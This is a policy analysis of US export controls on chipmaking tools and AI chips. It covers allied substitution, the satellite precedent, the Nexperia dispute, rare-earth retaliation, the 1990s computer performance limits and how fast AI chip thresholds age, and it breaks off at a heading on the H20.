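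Between 2022 and 2024, non-American toolmakers' sales to the Chinese firms that Washington has singled out grew by nearly 50 percent, while the share of American toolmakers' revenue that came from these firms fell, according to California Insider's *Probe Finds Loopholes Fuel China's Chipmaking Industry*, an account of the House report. These sales are better evidence of substitution than total sales because American companies could not freely supply these buyers, while foreign companies often could. The New York Fed likewise found that listed firms apparently bought more from foreign suppliers.

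Older lithography machines are the most important remaining gap in the controls. The House committee found that the rules barred only particular Chinese companies from buying advanced deep ultraviolet machines, so others could still import them. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) count several hundred deep ultraviolet machines of all kinds in China and expect that they can print millions of high-end processor dies this year.

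Washington could try to close these gaps by negotiating with its allies or by pressuring them. Whitney and colleagues favour a bargain in which the United States loosens some controls that its allies consider excessive, such as those on tools for 14-nanometre chips and some memory, in return for matching rules on more advanced tools. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would instead give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable restrictions on selling and servicing tools. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment.

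The Dutch government is lobbying to keep the semiconductor export control bill out of the annual American defence bill, where it would be more likely to pass. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026).

Like any effort to match rules among allies, the bill could reduce both errors at once, but it relies on allied governments to help enforce rules they oppose. During earlier talks, some reportedly said they would not cooperate if Washington extended the foreign direct product rule. Toolmakers can also escape American rules by removing American parts. One industry source told Whitney and colleagues that a Japanese company was doing this and advertising the result. ASML would find this much harder because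 it makes the light sources for its extreme ultraviolet machines in San Diego.

### Are American toolmakers being designed out?

Two CSIS reports reach nearly opposite conclusions about how much export controls have harmed American toolmakers. Whitney and colleagues argue that Chinese factories are redesigning their production to avoid American tools. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, disputes that the controls have done much damage.

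Whitney and colleagues rely on market shares and interviews. Chinese toolmakers won 47 percent of equipment tenders from Chinese foundries in the first eight months of 2023. Several American companies told the researchers that they had quickly lost share to foreign competitors, who sometimes cited the risk of future American rules to win sales. Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, also helped fund their report.

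Allen used company accounts to add up the Chinese revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the three largest American toolmakers. He found that it grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). ASML and the two leading Japanese companies also did better in China than in the rest of the world. The RAND Corporation funded Allen's report, and William Reinsch, one of Whitney's co-authors, reviewed a draft.

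The two sets of data are compatible. Suppose Chinese factories double their spending on tools from $20 billion to $40 billion, while the American share falls from 40 to 30 percent. American sales rise from $8 billion to $12 billion, but they would have reached $16 billion at the old share. Allen's figures measure the $4 billion gain, while Whitney and colleagues are concerned with the $4 billion shortfall. Allen also attributes much of the actual growth to Chinese companies buying early, before expected controls. If so, some of the sales he counts replaced later ones.

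Lam earned $2.89 billion in China in the quarter to 27 September 2026, or 35 percent of its revenue, compared with 43 percent a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). Its Chinese sales still grew by roughly a quarter, because its total revenue rose from about $5.3 billion to $8.3 billion. Lam nevertheless says that licence rules have reduced its revenue in China.

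Japanese companies have done worse. The five largest sold 1.47 trillion yen of equipment to China in the year to March 2026, down 12 percent and their first fall on record, according to 凤凰网, which cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Sales by the three that make wafer-processing machines fell 20 percent. The Chinese market was almost flat in 2025, at $49.3 billion, so a general slump cannot explain these falls. If Japanese toolmakers gained from American controls, they seem to have soon lost part of that gain to Chinese competitors.

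#### Selling from abroad

Allen did find one large effect, on where American companies ship from. In 2016, the three toolmakers sold $1.10 of equipment to China for every dollar of such equipment exported from the United States to China. By 2024, they sold $3.10. The share of their sales to China that shipped from the United States can therefore have been at most about nine-tenths in 2016 and about a third in 2024.

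Some early rules covered only tools shipped from the United States, and industry sources told Allen that companies had lawfully avoided them by shipping from other countries. Applied Materials and KLA have committed to large expansions in Singapore, and Lam has built its biggest factory in Malaysia. The timing suggests that the controls moved some work out of American factories even where American companies kept the sale, though lower wages and nearby customers may also have contributed. US export statistics count only goods leaving the country, so they miss sales from foreign factories and greatly understate what American toolmakers sell to China.

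Allen concludes that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls, because buyers lose trust and companies move production, but few of the benefits. This is a good argument against controls that a company can avoid by changing its shipping address. It is a weaker argument for strict controls in general, because a control on a product with no foreign substitute, such as extreme ultraviolet machines, can be both narrow and effective.

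### What the market shares can show

Estimates of the share of equipment that Chinese factories buy from domestic suppliers range from about 10 to 47 percent, mainly because the estimates measure different things.

| Reported by | What it measures | Period | Chinese toolmakers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | Value of tools bought in China | 2023 | 9.6%, or 15% by a Bernstein estimate |
| Whitney and colleagues | "Localisation rate" | 2022 to 2023 | 21% to 40% |
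| Whitney and colleagues | Foundry tenders won | January–August 2023 | 47% |
| 凤凰网 | Value of wafer-processing tools bought | 2021 to 2025 | 10% to 21% |
| Wang | Tools installed | 2024 to 2025 | about 25% to 35% |

The last row comes from *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), a Korean report on the same research, puts the Chinese share at 23 percent by value. If both figures described the same machines, the average foreign tool would cost about 1.8 times as much as the average Chinese one. Part of the gap between the two figures may also come from foreign machines that factories had bought but not yet installed.

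Chinese toolmakers have roughly doubled their share of the home market by value since 2021, to between a fifth and a quarter. The 40 percent figure for 2023 is a poor measure of what factories spent, and it probably overstates the early effect of the controls.

Chinese toolmakers' gains are also uneven. They had 12.6 percent of the world market for polishing tools in 2025, 10.2 percent for etching and cleaning, and 9.8 percent for deposition, but only 0.2 percent for lithography, according to CSET's *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026). They gained most in ion implanters, which alter silicon's electrical properties, after losing ground for five years. The claim in an American Affairs essay (2026) that the era of Chinese ascendancy in chipmaking equipment has arrived seems premature for lithography but plausible for etching, where the Chinese share of the home market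 rose from 10 to 37 percent in four years.

Nine of China's ten listed chip-tool makers raised their revenue by between 13.9 and 49.1 percent in the first half of 2026, but most did not improve their gross margins (Hsiao 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*).

None of these figures isolates the effect of the controls. Beijing set targets for replacing foreign tools in 2015, and some companies told Whitney and colleagues that officials require factories to buy most of their equipment from a list of approved Chinese suppliers. Allen points out that Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. But he also reports that the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working to remove American technology in 2019, when no significant American control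 applied to YMTC. Comparing the years before and after October 2022 will therefore miss part of the effect.

Public data also seldom separate American toolmakers' losses to Chinese rivals from their losses to Japanese or Dutch ones. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that the Commerce Department survey toolmakers about the tenders they win and lose.

### The satellite precedent

People who warn about design-out usually cite communications satellites, which the Hinrich Foundation's *Chipping Away at Global Semiconductor Supply Chains* calls the most notable earlier case. In the 1990s, investigators found that two American manufacturers had given China technical help after failed rocket launches. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's list to the State Department's list of weapons. From March 1999, a satellite built in Europe needed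 American permission for export if it contained even one listed American part, however cheap.

The French manufacturer Alcatel Space, later Thales Alenia Space, replaced those parts and sold satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning free of parts covered by the American International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Buyers could launch them on inexpensive Chinese rockets without American approval, and several did. The Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade group, later estimated that the rules had cost American manufacturers $21 billion in satellite sales between 1999 and 2009.

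That estimate comes from an interested party, and other changes hurt the Americans too. Demand for satellites collapsed with the telecommunications bust of 2001, and the world ordered only about 20 large ones in a typical year, so a few contracts could shift market shares sharply. In 2013 it emerged that "ITAR-free" satellites contained controlled parts that an American supplier had misclassified, and Thales Alenia stopped offering such satellites.

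In 2013 Congress allowed the controls to be relaxed, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014. Exports to China remained forbidden. Fifteen years after the restriction, American parts became easier to sell to Europe again, but European suppliers kept the skills they had developed.

The precedent applies best to tools that capable companies outside the United States already make, such as deposition and etching machines. It is a poor guide to extreme ultraviolet lithography, for which no "American-free" supplier exists. It also does not show that a slightly looser control would have avoided the damage, because the 1999 rule was extreme and covered even minor parts and close allies.

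### From the affiliates rule to rare earths

A rival with a monopoly of its own can retaliate as well as find substitutes. China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90 percent of the supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). These metals are used in powerful magnets and in some chipmaking equipment.

BIS put the Affiliates Rule into effect on 29 September 2025, extending its restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies. Ten days later China announced its broadest rare-earth controls. It added five elements to those already under licence and copied the American method of controlling goods made abroad. A foreign product could need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of its value, whereas the usual American threshold for controlled content is 25 percent.

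The timing suggests retaliation, though the rules are so detailed that Beijing had probably drafted them in advance. It had already begun requiring licences for seven other rare earths in April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs.

#### Nexperia

The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, shows how far an ownership rule can reach. Nexperia makes simple, cheap parts that carmakers use in huge numbers. BIS had listed its Chinese owner, Wingtech, in December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule automatically covered Nexperia.

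On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block major decisions at Nexperia, and a court in Amsterdam soon suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. The government said it feared that he was moving technology and production to China. Court papers show that American officials had told the Dutch in June that he would almost certainly have to leave for Nexperia to escape the coming restrictions. The Affiliates Rule was therefore part of the background to the Dutch intervention, though probably not its only cause. On 4 October China barred exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers in several countries warned of production stoppages.

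Each half of Nexperia lacked a production step that the other had. Its European factories made wafers, and a plant in Dongguan, China, packaged and tested them and handled about 70 percent of all shipments. After the European side stopped sending wafers in late October 2025, the Chinese side looked for other suppliers and gradually rebuilt its supply chain, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The European side is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

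Nexperia is suing Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, alleging that they set up a competing supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech rejects the claim and accuses the managers appointed by the Dutch court of discriminating against Chinese investors (Global Times, 2026, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*).

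Suspending the American rule has not reunited Nexperia. In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct the company's business, with fines of up to €300 million if it does. Wingtech says Nexperia's managers have proposed a "Two Circles" structure in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would control the rest. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), the managers deny that they are currently seeking to divide the company but say the Chinese subsidiaries have in effect already separated. They also argue that, because of export controls, returning control to Wingtech would endanger the business.

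#### The suspensions and their renewal

Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. In November, the United States suspended its new Affiliates Rule for a year, and China did the same with its October rare-earth controls. China separately suspended a ban on selling American buyers gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and other manufacturers use.

When the year ended, both sides extended the main suspensions to 10 January 2027 rather than letting their controls return or withdrawing them for good. Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, describes this as an extension of a joint truce before the two presidents' next meeting. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) notes that the governments were still negotiating a lasting trade deal.

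Several controls stayed in force throughout the truce. Exporters in China still need case-by-case licences for the seven rare earths restricted in April 2025, including two that manufacturers use in magnets for electric cars and missiles. Washington also added a major control during the truce, the remote-access rule of 19 November 2026, which includes licence requirements for five more countries. Five days later, Beijing nevertheless extended its suspension of the gallium ban to 27 January but kept a ban on sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The truce seems to cover particular measures and leave each government free to add others, at least for now.

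Washington thus set aside a rule it had considered necessary to stop evasion. The deal also covered tariffs and other trade issues, so rare earths may not have been decisive. But they gave Beijing something to offer in exchange, and how broadly Washington could apply an export control in practice came to depend partly on Chinese supplies.

### Why countries give up cheap suppliers

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger model a powerful country that threatens to cut off trade. It can demand no more from a customer than the customer would lose if trade stopped. The customer can reduce that loss in advance by supporting other suppliers, but it then gives up some of the benefit of buying from the best one.

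Suppose a country earns 100 when it relies on a powerful country's technology and would earn 60 if it were cut off. The powerful country can extract up to 40. If the first country builds a substitute, it earns 95 with trade and 80 without, so the powerful country can then extract at most 15.

| | Income with trade | Income if cut off | Largest possible demand | Income after that demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
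| Relies on the powerful country | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Builds a substitute | 95 | 80 | 15 | 80 |

A country that expects the largest demand will build the substitute. It gives up 5 in efficiency but ends up 20 better off, while the powerful country loses 25 of leverage. A country that expects a demand of only 10 will stay dependent, because it then keeps 90 rather than the 85 it would keep by building the substitute. In this example, switching leaves the country better off only if the expected demand is above 20, so a powerful country can preserve its leverage by using little of it, provided others believe it will continue to do so.

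In the model, one country's decision also affects the others, because many technologies become cheaper or more useful as more people use them. When one customer leaves, the shared system becomes less attractive to the rest, and more of them have reason to leave. Each country may be protecting itself sensibly, but together they split the world economy more than any of them would like.

Clayton and colleagues also find that a supplier's leverage rises steeply as it approaches a monopoly. Suppose suppliers are imperfect substitutes, and a 1 percent rise in one supplier's relative price reduces its relative sales by 2 percent. If a supplier with a share *s* of the market disappears, the cost of obtaining the same useful input is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). Cutting a supplier's share from 90 to 80 percent therefore lowers the multiple from 10 to 5, while cutting it from 50 to 40 percent lowers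 it only from 2 to about 1.7. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could gain much of their security by diversifying a few critical inputs, with little overall fragmentation. Rare-earth refining is an obvious candidate, as is lithography for China.

The model fits American pressure on the Netherlands and Chinese pressure over rare earths better than it fits the chip controls themselves. It describes a threat that the powerful country would rather not carry out, but Washington wants to deny China the technology and has carried out most of its threats. Losing leverage matters less to a government that has already decided to use it. The model still explains why YMTC began replacing American tools before it had to, and why a toolmaker in an allied country might remove American parts from machines it can still sell legally.

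### How much would a full split cost?

The best-known estimate for the chip industry comes from a 2021 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group. In their scenario, each major region builds a complete supply chain able to meet its own demand at 2019 levels. This would take at least $1 trillion in extra upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 percent. At 2024 world chip sales of $630.5 billion, buyers would pay about $220 billion to $410 billion more a year for the same number of chips.

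The industry group had an interest in showing that self-sufficiency is expensive, and the scenario goes far beyond the present split. American and allied companies still supply most of China's tools, and few governments are trying to make every kind of chip at home. The estimate is more useful as a rough upper limit on the cost of duplicating factories. It excludes innovations that might be lost if engineers stopped learning from one another.

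Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers tried to include that loss in a 2022 paper for the World Trade Organization. They modeled a world divided into an American-led and a Chinese-led bloc, with barriers high enough to stop almost all trade between them. Companies in the model pick up ideas from imported goods, so a country that loses advanced suppliers also improves its own technology more slowly. The simulated split reduced welfare by as much as 12 percent in some regions, and poorer regions lost most because they had the most to learn.

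Without that spread of ideas, the losses were substantially smaller. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much a country learns through trade, which economists find hard to measure. The scenario cuts off nearly all trade between the blocs, including food and clothing, so its result cannot be scaled down to give the cost of controls on AI chips and tools. The model also counts China's slower learning as a loss to the world, whereas Washington intends the controls to slow China's progress in certain technologies.

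## Why might a control need continual adjustment?

An export limit stays the same until officials rewrite it, but the reasons for it depend on technology and foreign supply, which keep changing. The argument for continual adjustment has four steps:

1. A control is worth its cost only while the item matters for a use that the government fears.
2. It is also worth its cost only while the buyer cannot readily get a comparable item elsewhere.
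3. Both conditions change as engineers find new methods and new suppliers enter the market.
4. A fixed limit therefore becomes too broad, too narrow or both.

A limit can become both too broad and too narrow because hardware and methods improve at the same time. Suppose a government restricts chips that are faster than today's ordinary ones. A few years later, ordinary chips exceed the limit, so the rule blocks harmless sales. By then, programmers may also have learned to do the task the government was worried about on chips the rule still allows, so the rule no longer prevents it.

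The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the conclusion doesn't settle whether the limit should rise or fall. The main precedent is the American limit on computer exports, which officials raised almost a thousandfold in about eight years.

### The computer limits of the 1990s

From 1984 to 1991, the United States and Japan controlled supercomputers by naming the ten or so fastest models. They then switched to a limit of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Engineers calculated a computer's MTOPS from its hardware, mainly the speed of its processing elements and the length of the numbers they handled. TPP, the later measure for AI chips, works similarly.

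The limit was soon outdated. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, describes how makers of workstations, powerful desktop machines for engineers, began to find themselves regulated as supercomputer companies. When President Clinton visited one of them, Silicon Graphics, in early 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it.

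The table follows the history in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress. The figures from 1996 onward apply to civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India. Military buyers in those countries faced lower limits until August 2000.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of previous limit |
|---|---|---|
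| 1991 | 195 | – |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

From February 1994 to January 2002 the limit doubled about every 14 months on average.

Congress added a second threshold in a defence act for 1998. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to one of those 50 countries. Officials had ten days to object, and if any of the departments involved objected, the exporter needed a licence. Officials also had to check on each of these computers after delivery.

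The number of computers above the threshold grew faster than the department had expected. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Report* (1999) counted 390 in the first reporting year. By January 2002 the department had a backlog of about 700 inspections, including some for computers that were no longer advanced enough to be controlled. By then, presidents had raised the notification threshold in several steps to 85,000 MTOPS. If it had stayed at 2,000, it would have covered most new desktop computers of 2004, which rated 6,000 to 12,000.

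#### The evidence for the last increase

When a limit falls behind, officials have good reason to review it, but that doesn't determine how far they should raise it. In its report to Congress on the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, the government predicted that servers of about that power, built from 32 Intel Itanium processors, would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten companies the government had named and found that only one was making such a server.

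The Commerce Department had relied mainly on the computer industry for this forecast and had not formally studied foreign availability. The report to Congress also contained little of the legally required analysis of what a foreign military could do with computers that fell between the old and new limits. Commerce insisted that its review had been thorough. The State Department acknowledged the report's shortcomings but defended the increase, arguing that buyers could link smaller computers together. That argument may well have justified a higher limit, but it was not the one the government had given Congress.

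#### The change of metric in 2006

The unit used to measure computer performance also needed updating. In 2000 GAO reported that government experts and industry representatives considered MTOPS outdated because it did not account for new processor designs or linked computers. Five years later the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum in which exporting countries coordinate such controls, adopted a replacement called adjusted peak performance. The United States put it into effect in April 2006 (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006).

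The new formula measures additions and multiplications per second, in trillions, on numbers at least 64 bits long, and weights the result by processor type. It suits scientific simulation, but AI chips do most of their work on much shorter numbers. Because the formula misses most of their speed, BIS had to write another measure for them in 2022.

### A lower bound and an upper bound

Goodman and colleagues tried to replace bargaining over each new threshold with a method. They began with three conditions: an important military use must need a powerful computer, the rival must have the skill to exploit that computer, and the exporting government must be able to control it. The second condition matters because a country that cannot build an advanced fighter gains little from a computer that can design one.

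They then looked for the range of limits that would satisfy these conditions.

The **lower bound** is the most powerful computer that the rival can get regardless of what the exporting government does. The rival may build this computer itself or buy a foreign one that is too common to control. Goodman and colleagues considered a computer hard to control if it was small, if manufacturers made it in large numbers and sold it through many channels, or if buyers could easily add processors later. They assumed officials could control a new model for about two years. A limit below this bound burdens exporters without denying the rival anything.

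The **upper bound** is the least computing power needed for any important military task that requires more than the lower bound. To find it, Goodman and colleagues asked the people who did this work what was the least powerful computer they could manage with. If the limit is set above this bound, the rival can buy a computer powerful enough for that task.

In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. The first important group of tasks above it, which included developing acoustic sensors and processing radar images, began at about 7,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 was therefore both enforceable and useful.

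Goodman and colleagues expected that range to close in 1997, when the lower bound would reach about 7,600 and a limit could no longer protect the tasks at 7,000. A limit could still protect a second group of tasks, including military weather forecasting, that began at about 10,000. But they expected the lower bound to pass 16,000 before 2000, after which a limit could protect only the most demanding military operations.

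When the bounds cross, no sensible limit exists, because any limit low enough to cover the task is too low to enforce. But new tasks can appear above the lower bound as computers improve, so a control may become useful again. Because both bounds move, Goodman and colleagues recommended updating them at least once a year.

The method is more convincing than some of the numbers. In 1998 GAO criticised the study for lacking evidence that the computers were uncontrollable and for not assessing how countries of concern could use them. It also found that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had not identified the computing levels at which particular countries could carry out military tasks. The upper bound was therefore partly a guess based on what Americans needed. CISAC's follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded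 that the controls were still viable but much weaker than before, because few tasks clearly met all three conditions.

### How fast a chip limit ages

Suppose BIS sets a limit at the level of the best AI chip and leaves it there, while the best chip doubles in performance every *d* years. After *t* years the limit stands at this fraction of the frontier:

limit ÷ best chip = 2^(−t/d)

| Years since the limit was set | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 1.43 years |
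|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 38% |
| 4 | 25% | 14% |
| 6 | 12.5% | 5% |

The last column uses the growth in 16-bit speed that the MIT group measured for Nvidia's chips. The actual limit has fallen behind about as quickly. When BIS issued the threshold of 4,800 TPP in October 2022, it was close to the performance of the 2020 A100 but already less than a third of the H100's. It is now less than a tenth of the B300's.

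These figures measure how far a limit has fallen behind the best chip. In the two-bound framework, the best chip the rival can get anyway matters more. If only American companies make the fast chips and BIS can track them, a limit at a quarter of the best chip's performance can still be enforceable.

For AI chips, the lower bound depends on whether one considers the quality of foreign chips or their quantity. Huawei's best chip of 2026 has a TPP of about 8,000, so a limit of 4,800 is already below what a Chinese buyer can get at home. But Huawei's total output is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, too little to count as foreign availability. Goodman and colleagues could compare individual machines because many military tasks ran on a single machine. For AI, it is more useful to compare the total computing power a rival can assemble with the total a task needs.

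The upper bound is harder to find. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks, while running a finished model to analyse intelligence reports may take only a few chips. There seems to be no public list of military AI tasks and the minimum computing power each needs, so officials have the same gap in evidence that GAO found in 1998.

### Changes that a chip limit misses

#### Better algorithms

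The minimum requirement for a task usually falls over time because programmers find better methods. Goodman and colleagues saw this in weapons design, and it has happened much faster in AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to about 4.7-fold a year after two years.

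Algorithms account for only part of this. Chips also became cheaper, and competition reduced the premium companies could charge for a new capability. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an MIT study that separates these causes, estimates that prices fell five- to tenfold a year and that algorithms contributed about threefold.

The B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. Even at the threefold rate, better algorithms would make up that difference in just under three years, and an H20 could then do roughly what a B300 does now. This is a rough estimate, because the threefold figure describes the cost of running models and TPP is a poor measure of how well a chip does that work. The B300's owner would benefit from the same algorithms, so the gap between the two buyers would remain. But if Washington fears a particular capability that needs a B300 today, the H20's owner would have it by then.

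Chip limits soon stop restricting access to some capabilities. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. A limit on data-centre chips can therefore delay a rival only briefly on tasks that need one copy of a model, though it has more effect on tasks that need thousands of copies at once.

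#### From training to running models

BIS designed its first AI chip limits mainly around training. The H20 then showed that a chip could be weak at training but strong at running models. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* adds that the distinction between training and running models is fading, because developers now use the output of running models to train and improve them. The think tank recommended extending the controls to chips that specialise in running models.

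An arithmetic measure also understates growth in this kind of computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports an index of how well hardware runs AI agents, which accounts for memory and the links between chips. The world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year on this index, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. A regulator that tracked only arithmetic would have missed a further increase of almost 1.8-fold.

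#### Linking many weaker chips

Computer buyers got around the old limits by linking cheap machines. In 2000, GAO judged the controls ineffective because engineers had used parts anyone could buy to build clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit was 28,000.

Clusters were an imperfect substitute for supercomputers. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer's software did automatically. Goodman and colleagues had estimated that about two-thirds of the weapons research they examined could run adequately on linked computers, but some tasks could not be divided among machines.

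AI training can be split efficiently among chips if the links between them are fast, so linking chips is a more serious problem for today's limits. But training still takes a great many chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI.

#### When the bounds would cross

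These changes combine. Suppose a feared task needs 100 units of computing power, and the rival can assemble only one without restricted chips. The rival's supply doubles every year, and better algorithms cut the requirement to a third.

| Year | Rival's supply | Task's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 33 |
| 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.7 |

The bounds cross during the third year, even though the rival started with a hundredth of what it needed. If its supply had grown but its needs had stayed the same, they would have crossed in the seventh year. A government that tracks foreign factories but not algorithms would therefore expect its control to last much longer than it does.

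### Which way should the limit move?

Whether an old limit on chip performance should rise depends on what the control is for. If Washington wants to block only militarily decisive uses, it has no reason to restrict a chip just because that chip was exceptional four years ago, and it should raise the limit as faster chips become ordinary and easy to get. If it wants a growing lead, it should leave the limit alone, so that the gap between the best chips and those it allows to be exported widens as chips improve.

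| Change | Aim: block decisive military uses | Aim: a growing lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips above the limit become ordinary | Raise the limit, unless they make a feared use possible | Keep the limit |
| The rival can get comparable chips elsewhere in quantity | Raise the limit above those chips | Raise it too, unless other suppliers agree to stop selling |
| Weaker chips become able to do a feared task | Lower the limit if BIS can enforce it, otherwise give up on that task | Keep the limit, because both sides gain |

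Under the first aim, better hardware is usually a reason to raise the limit, while better algorithms can be a reason to lower it. "Keep up with technology" is therefore a poor instruction for officials, because they need to know which technology has changed.

Even a government that wants a growing lead will eventually have to adjust its limit. If Huawei could supply as many 8,000-TPP chips as Chinese developers wanted, a limit of 4,800 would no longer slow those developers and would only reduce Nvidia's sales.

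After 1991 the computer limits only rose, while most changes to the AI chip controls since 2022 have tightened them. Different aims explain much of this contrast. In the 1990s officials mostly asked which machines they could still control, and the minimum performance of those machines rose every year. In 2022 Jake Sullivan called for as large a lead as possible. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rules of that October as a "calibrated approach" to China's military modernisation and surveillance that would not undercut American technology leadership or unduly interfere with trade. An official following Sullivan would leave the 4,800 limit where it is, but one following BIS's description would at least have to ask which chips above it still matter.

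### How AI timelines change the choice

The choice also depends on when powerful AI arrives. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, contrasts two views. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that extremely powerful AI could emerge by 2026 or 2027, which would justify strict controls. Ben Thompson, author of the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts that the controls will work if progress takes a decade or more, because China could build its own chip industry in that time.

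If powerful AI arrives soon, strict limits keep Chinese developers short of chips when the chips matter most, and it matters little that China might be self-sufficient ten years later. If powerful AI takes longer, the United States gives up years of sales and speeds up a competitor, and China has its own chips by the time the AI arrives. The center also warns that if China came to depend less on Taiwanese chips while the United States still needed them, Beijing might see less economic cost in attacking Taiwan.

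Suppose a strict limit brings a net benefit *B* if powerful AI comes early and a net loss *C* if it comes late. If *p* is the probability that it comes early, the limit is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (B + C)

The limit is worthwhile at any probability above 25 percent if the benefit is three times the loss, and above 50 percent if the two are equal. Someone who doubts that powerful AI is near can therefore still support strict limits if the possible benefit is large enough. A fixed policy is hard to defend under this formula because *p* changes with each year of AI progress and *C* changes with China's chip output.

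The center concludes that controls should be flexible because nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive. This is sensible, but officials cannot fully reverse a wrong decision. They cannot recall chips already sold if powerful AI arrives early. If they withhold chips and it arrives late, lifting the control will not remove China's factories and software. The harm from selling shrinks faster, because if performance doubles every two years, the best chip in the world will have a quarter of the performance of the leading chip four years later. This favours selling if powerful AI is a decade away, but much less so if it is two years away, because the chips sold would still be among the best.

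"Arrival" may not be a single date either. The benefit the center describes on the short timeline comes from limiting China's ability to deploy advanced AI at scale. A rival that trains or downloads a powerful model still needs many chips to run millions of copies. Limits could therefore keep some of their value after the first powerful models exist, but only if they cover chips that are good at running models.

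## What does repeated change cost?

Exporters can plan much more easily for a limit that rises by a known method than for one that changes with trade negotiations. In the nine months from April 2025, the Trump administration restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, allowed them again in return for a share of the proceeds, and then opened sales of the much more powerful H200. Officials explained these changes partly by progress in technology and partly by what Washington could get in return.

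### Adjustment and bargaining

An adjustment follows new evidence about technology, foreign supply or use. In a bargain, a government changes a control to get something in return, such as money or a trade concession. Officials can describe either as keeping up with technology, so an observer has to look at the circumstances of the decision to tell which it was.

One sign that officials are following evidence is that something relevant to the risk changed before they acted. Before BIS tightened the chip limits in October 2023, for example, Nvidia had released the A800 and H800, which trained models almost as well as the restricted chips. The terms of the change are another sign, because a laboratory test or a limit on buyers can make a sale safer, while a payment to the government cannot. Officials who follow evidence should also be able to say what new evidence would make them reverse the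 decision.

In the clearest bargain of 2025, China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets, and in July BIS dropped the licence requirement it had imposed on chip-design software in May. The software was still just as useful to Chinese chip designers, but the bargain may have been a good one because American manufacturers needed the magnets.

### The H20, restricted and released

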